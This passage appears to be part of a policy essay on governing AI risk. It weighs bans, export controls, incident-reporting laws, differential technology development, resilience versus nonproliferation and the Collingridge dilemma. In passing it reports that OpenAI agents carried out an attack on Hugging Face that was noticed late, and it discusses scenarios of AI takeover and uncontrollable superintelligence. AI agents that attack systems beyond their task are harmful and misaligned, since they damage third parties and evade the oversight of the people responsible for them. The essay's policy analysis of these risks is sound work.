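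Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, reviewed past bans and found that they tend to work when the technology is easy to see, few people want it, and one authority can enforce the rules. Frontier AI's enormous data centres make it easy to see, but it doesn't meet the other two conditions. Sandberg also found that bans discourage open research and commercial sales more than the technology itself, because criminals are already breaking the law. A ban on powerful AI might therefore restrain public companies more effectively than a secret military project.

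Efforts to slow AI development have achieved less. US limits on exports of advanced chips slow developers in other countries but not American ones. Europe has mostly delayed its own rules rather than AI development. The same amending law postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that help employers choose staff, to December 2027 and August 2028.

Conditions are more common, because a government can impose them on anyone who wants to sell in its market. The RAISE Act requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents to New York State. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq, and developers had to start registering in November. The EU AI Act also requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the AI law research institute LawAI,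 warns that this duty has important limits, and that incidents like the attack on Hugging Face may go unreported unless regulators interpret the duty according to its purpose. It raises the same worry about two other cases from 2026, one involving RubyGems in May and the other a breach of an Australian government health portal in June.

Companies also have a reason to hide incidents. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that blaming people for creating risks encourages them to take care, but also encourages them to conceal what went wrong, which can make the danger worse. A reporting law should therefore punish a company much more for hiding an incident than for having one.

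The last two options work even if nobody can influence AI at all. In 2010, trading algorithms set off a flash crash, a sudden sell-off that wiped trillions of dollars off the paper value of shares before emergency rules stopped trading. Google DeepMind's Allan Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that flash crashes still happen frequently, but exchanges halt trading when prices move too suddenly and have rules for reversing the trades. In the model's terms, p is still high, but s is now low.

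As an example of compensation, Sandberg mentions the American music and film industries, which repeatedly asked Congress to outlaw recording machines. Most of these attempts failed, but some led to a tax on recording media that went to the industries. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly suggest taxing AI companies to support journalism and the arts, along with strengthening safety nets for people who lose their jobs. Compensation can work for harms like lost income, but not for deaths.

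### Can people change the order in which technologies arrive?

During China's Warring States period, the followers of the philosopher Mo Zi tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbours. They also taught besieged cities how to defend themselves, hoping to make conquest impractical. Sandberg thinks this may be the earliest attempt at differential technology development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.

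The idea appeals to people who doubt that anyone can stop a technology permanently. Even if humanity eventually develops every important technology it can, it may have some choice about the order. Sandberg imagines a history in which people had vaccines before they crossed the oceans, which might have prevented the great epidemics in the Americas.

Dafoe gives seat belts as an example of a protective technology that came too late, since they could have been ready for the first cars but arrived decades later. He also mentions defences against a danger, such as a vaccine developed before the disease spreads, and substitutes, such as solar power cheap enough that nobody wants to burn coal.

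The risk from a dangerous AI capability depends partly on how long it exists before there is a good defence. Suppose that the capability arrives in year 10 and the defence in year 13, and that each year between them carries a 5 per cent chance of disaster. The risk over the three years is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent. If researchers complete the defence two years sooner, only one dangerous year remains, and the risk falls to 5 per cent. Delaying the capability by two years has the same effect, provided that work on the defence continues at the same pace. If the defenders need the new capability to test their defence, the delay also sets the defence back two years, and the risk stays at 14 per cent.

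Dafoe thinks the idea is very important and underlies the whole field of AI safety, but he has two doubts about how often it can work. First, somebody has to identify two feasible technologies, one of which nobody else is already pursuing. Knowing even one feasible next step is worth a fortune in business, so people are unlikely to find two very often. Second, they have to predict what each technology would lead to, including the later technologies it makes possible and their effects. People have a poor record at this even for technologies already in use.

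These doubts are weaker for some projects than for others. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, pointed out that AI alignment doesn't require choosing between two distant futures, because nearly everyone wants AI systems to do as they are told, and the aim is just to do more alignment work than the market would pay for. Dafoe agreed that this work is a good bet. Fixing flaws in hospital software also needs little foresight, since the fixes will be useful no matter who attacks the hospital. Developing brain implants that are supposed to help people keep up with superintelligence, however, needs a great deal of foresight.

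### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to rely mainly on resilience, by which they mean a society's capacity to deal with harm. Their definition is broader than that of Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, and covers measures from early warning systems to a free press. They contrast resilience with nonproliferation, which uses licences, export controls or bans on open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) to limit who can obtain powerful AI.

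*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a May 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, objects to nonproliferation on practical grounds. It argues that the methods for building AI are widely known and that freely available models are only months behind the best ones. Restrictions can therefore delay the spread of AI capabilities by only a few months, and governments would have to make them harsher and harder to escape as training got cheaper. The essay also argues that it is unfair to restrict companies and ordinary users, who have done no harm, to stop a few criminals.

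Their other objection is that nonproliferation relies on a single barrier. If a thief copies a model, or somebody finds a much cheaper way to train one, a society that relied on that barrier has no other protection. Nonproliferation would also leave a few companies supplying everyone, so a single flaw could affect thousands of products at once, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

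People who favor preparing for harm cite the early internet as their main evidence. Worms did billions of dollars' worth of damage, and for a while 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites. Companies responded by paying people to report flaws, improving their browsers and learning to repair software faster, and governments didn't restrict access to computers. Programs called fuzzers, which bombard software with odd inputs until something breaks, have for years been far better than people at finding certain flaws. Anyone can download them, but they have become mainly a tool for defenders, who know their own systems better than an attacker does. Similarly, a terrorist who gets advice from an AI about a biological weapon still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments can make all of those harder to get, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

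It's a good argument, though the comparison with fuzzers is less apt now. A fuzzer finds a flaw, and then a person has to turn it into an attack. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together to do both. Defenders can use such agents too, but a small hospital with one technician may take months to repair a flaw that an agent can exploit in an hour.

Governments spend little on resilience despite its usefulness, and Narayanan and Kapoor blame the number of people who have to cooperate. Congress has to provide money, agencies have to share information, and thousands of schools and hospitals have to act on it. But a president can restrict a few AI companies with a signature. An option that needs little trajectory control may therefore still need a great deal of ordinary administration.

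### When there is no second chance

Resilience only helps if someone survives to recover. Nielsen uses the term "recipe for ruin" for a cheap, simple method by which a small group could do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of one today. Preparation can sometimes remove the danger, because whether a method is a recipe for ruin often depends on what defenses people already have. A virus that is deadly in one population could be harmless in another that is already immune, and long-range missiles are less dangerous to a country that built a working missile shield first.

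But Nielsen worries that some recipes would be nearly impossible to defend against under any circumstances. His most extreme example is a cheap way of making a large black hole on the Earth's surface, which he considers conceivable but implausible. He finds self-replicating machines that consume everything around them more plausible. Researchers once accidentally made mousepox far more lethal, and later work produced a version that killed even vaccinated mice, which hints that biology may contain such recipes too. If such a recipe exists, the only protection is not to develop the knowledge that leads to it, and Nielsen thinks superintelligence would probably bring its discovery much closer.

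Narayanan and Kapoor call a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI "speculative", meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but it was always going to either hit or miss, and further observations settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend more research on AI risk for the same reason. The analogy is incomplete, because developers learn how very powerful AI behaves partly by building it, while astronomers could watch the asteroid without bringing it any closer.

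They also argue that nobody would give an AI system important powers until it had proved reliable on smaller tasks, so a dangerous one would fail early and its makers would redesign it. The attack on Hugging Face counts against this, because it happened before anyone had trusted those agents with anything important.

Invented numbers show where the disagreement lies. A cyberattack with the figures used earlier has an expected loss of 40, and a large programme of repairs might halve s, which would reduce that loss by 20. An AI takeover that nobody could recover from might have a probability of 2 per cent and do damage of 10,000, for an expected loss of 200. A restriction on dangerous models that cut the probability by a tenth, to 1.8 per cent, would also reduce the expected loss by 20. If the two policies cost the same, people should prefer the repairs if they think a takeover is less likely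 than 2 per cent, and the restriction if they think it is more likely.

People can act before they agree on that number. Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience measures into four groups, and they expect three of the groups to help whatever AI turns out to be. Those three include measures such as protecting whistleblowers, hiring technical experts into government, and helping defenders adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the fourth group, which includes encouraging open models and having several competing regulators, could make a superintelligence harder to control. They still recommend trying these measures cautiously and being ready to change course. That may not be possible with open models, because nobody can take back a model that thousands of people have downloaded. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, rejects their view of AI but argues that their policies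 may be correct anyway, because letting defences fall behind is most dangerous when the technology is abnormal.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Every option that involves changing AI itself has a timing problem. People can change a technology most easily when it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, factories, laws and habits have grown up around it, and change is slow and expensive. This is called the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, who wrote about the social control of technology around 1980. Builders, for example, had put asbestos in many buildings before people realised that it damaged their health.

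A government can regulate AI too early or too late. A strict rule written in 2015 might have targeted the wrong kind of system, because nobody was then building agents out of language models. A rule written in 2035 might come after banks and ministries already depend on those agents. *Radical Optionality* notes that delay carries its own risks, even though uncertainty makes it tempting.

A partial way out is to act early on the things that will make later action easier. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a new kind of AI agent will prove harmful. The government has three choices:

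- Ban it now, which costs 10 in lost benefits.
- Wait, and remove it if it proves harmful. By then so many firms will rely on it that removal costs 60. The expected cost is 0.3 × 60 = 18.
- Spend 2 now on registering the agents and requiring an off switch and a manual backup, so that later removal costs only 20. The expected cost is 2 + 0.3 × 20 = 8.

The third choice is the cheapest here. LawAI makes a related argument for keeping options open. It assumes that AI could transform society within ten years, that nobody knows how, and that governments will end up overseeing it regardless. If governments will eventually need inspectors and expertise, it makes sense to start hiring now. Reporting laws like New York's fit this approach because officials can learn from the reports what is going wrong while the industry is still changing.

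But keeping options open works only if the harm leaves time to use them. If the agent in the example could kill everyone before anyone noticed a problem, the cost of removing it later would not matter, and the government would have to decide without the knowledge it wanted.

Dafoe advises asking, before making an investment, whether it will make it hard to choose another path. Companies are now spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres. If governments want these to contain equipment that lets inspectors verify a pause, including it in new data centres will be cheaper than adding it to old ones.

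### Does preparation weaken the will to prevent?

People who want to stop dangerous AI sometimes worry that talk of resilience will make everyone complacent. This worry has three versions, some stronger than others.

One reason to spend less on prevention after preparing is that prevention then saves less. If preparation has lowered s from 0.8 to 0.1, reducing p by a tenth saves 0.5 instead of 4. Spending less on prevention is then sensible, as long as s really has fallen.

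People have less reason to prevent a loss they won't bear. Ehrlich and Becker, quoted on the blog Healthcare Economist, say market insurance would usually discourage people from protecting themselves if premiums didn't depend on how well they did so, because a loss would no longer hurt them much. Premiums that fall when people take more care give them a reason to take it. Similarly, an AI company has less reason to make its models safe if taxpayers pay to protect hospitals from them. Making the company liable for the damage, or charging it for the defences in proportion to the risk it creates, would restore the incentive.

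The remaining version is about attention and money. A minister who has announced a cyber defence programme may feel that she has dealt with AI and refuse to see people who want a treaty. This could happen, and Ihori and McGuire's example of two ministries shows how preparation could displace prevention entirely. Narayanan and Kapoor fear the reverse, that governments which concentrate on restricting AI will neglect defences against the harms that restrictions fail to prevent. Nobody seems to have measured either effect for AI.

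Preparation can also directly help prevent harm. Criminals who demand a ransom for stolen files gain less from a hospital that has good backups, so they may not bother to attack it. An exercise in which officials try to run a city without its AI systems could show them how dependent they have become and make them more willing to limit that dependence. An early warning system helps with both preparation and prevention. The attack on Hugging Face succeeded partly because OpenAI noticed its agents' behaviour so late.

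### What to do in each of the four situations

The right mixture of options is different for each of the four combinations of system control and trajectory control.

If people have both kinds of control, every option is available, and a general ban would give up benefits for little gain. Governments should prohibit particular abuses, set conditions on who may give orders to powerful systems, and compensate workers who lose their jobs. Most of the remaining danger comes from people who misuse obedient systems, so protecting likely targets is worthwhile here too.

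If the systems are obedient but nobody directs the race, long delays and broad prohibitions aren't available. Dafoe warns that solving alignment would not be enough, because great powers could each have AI that served them faithfully in a conflict with the others. Hardened targets, adapted institutions and compensation still work, and a country can still set conditions in its own market. Armed forces could build in pauses, as stock exchanges do, so that two countries' systems can't escalate a crisis within minutes, before their leaders can intervene. Countries should also look for ways to gain some control over the race. Dafoe suggests letting each side's AI negotiate inside a sealed system that reveals only the final deal. Neither side would then learn the other's secrets if the talks failed, which might make both more willing to bargain.

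Prohibition and delay matter most if nobody could steer a superintelligence but people can still decline to build one. A ban needn't cover all AI. Dafoe describes a world in which alignment works only up to a certain level of capability. If countries coordinated and knew roughly where that level was, they could use AI below it and avoid anything above it. They would need conditions and inspections to keep developers below that level, and more research to locate it. Preparation would still help against accidents with the weaker systems, but it couldn't replace the ban.

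The hardest case is AI that nobody can steer or prevent. Governments can then only reduce the damage. Weaker systems will probably come first, and a country that can run its water, power and food supply without AI will suffer less from them. Institutions can adapt, and governments can support people who lose their work. Refuges with several years of food might save a few people from a disaster, unless the AI seeks them out. If the first uncontrollable system kills everyone, none of these measures will have helped. But no government can be certain that it is in this case rather than the previous one, where a ban is possible. If it is 90 per cent sure, working for a ban still has a tenth of the value it would have if a ban were known to be possible. With everyone's lives at stake, that may still be worth more than all the refuges the government could build.
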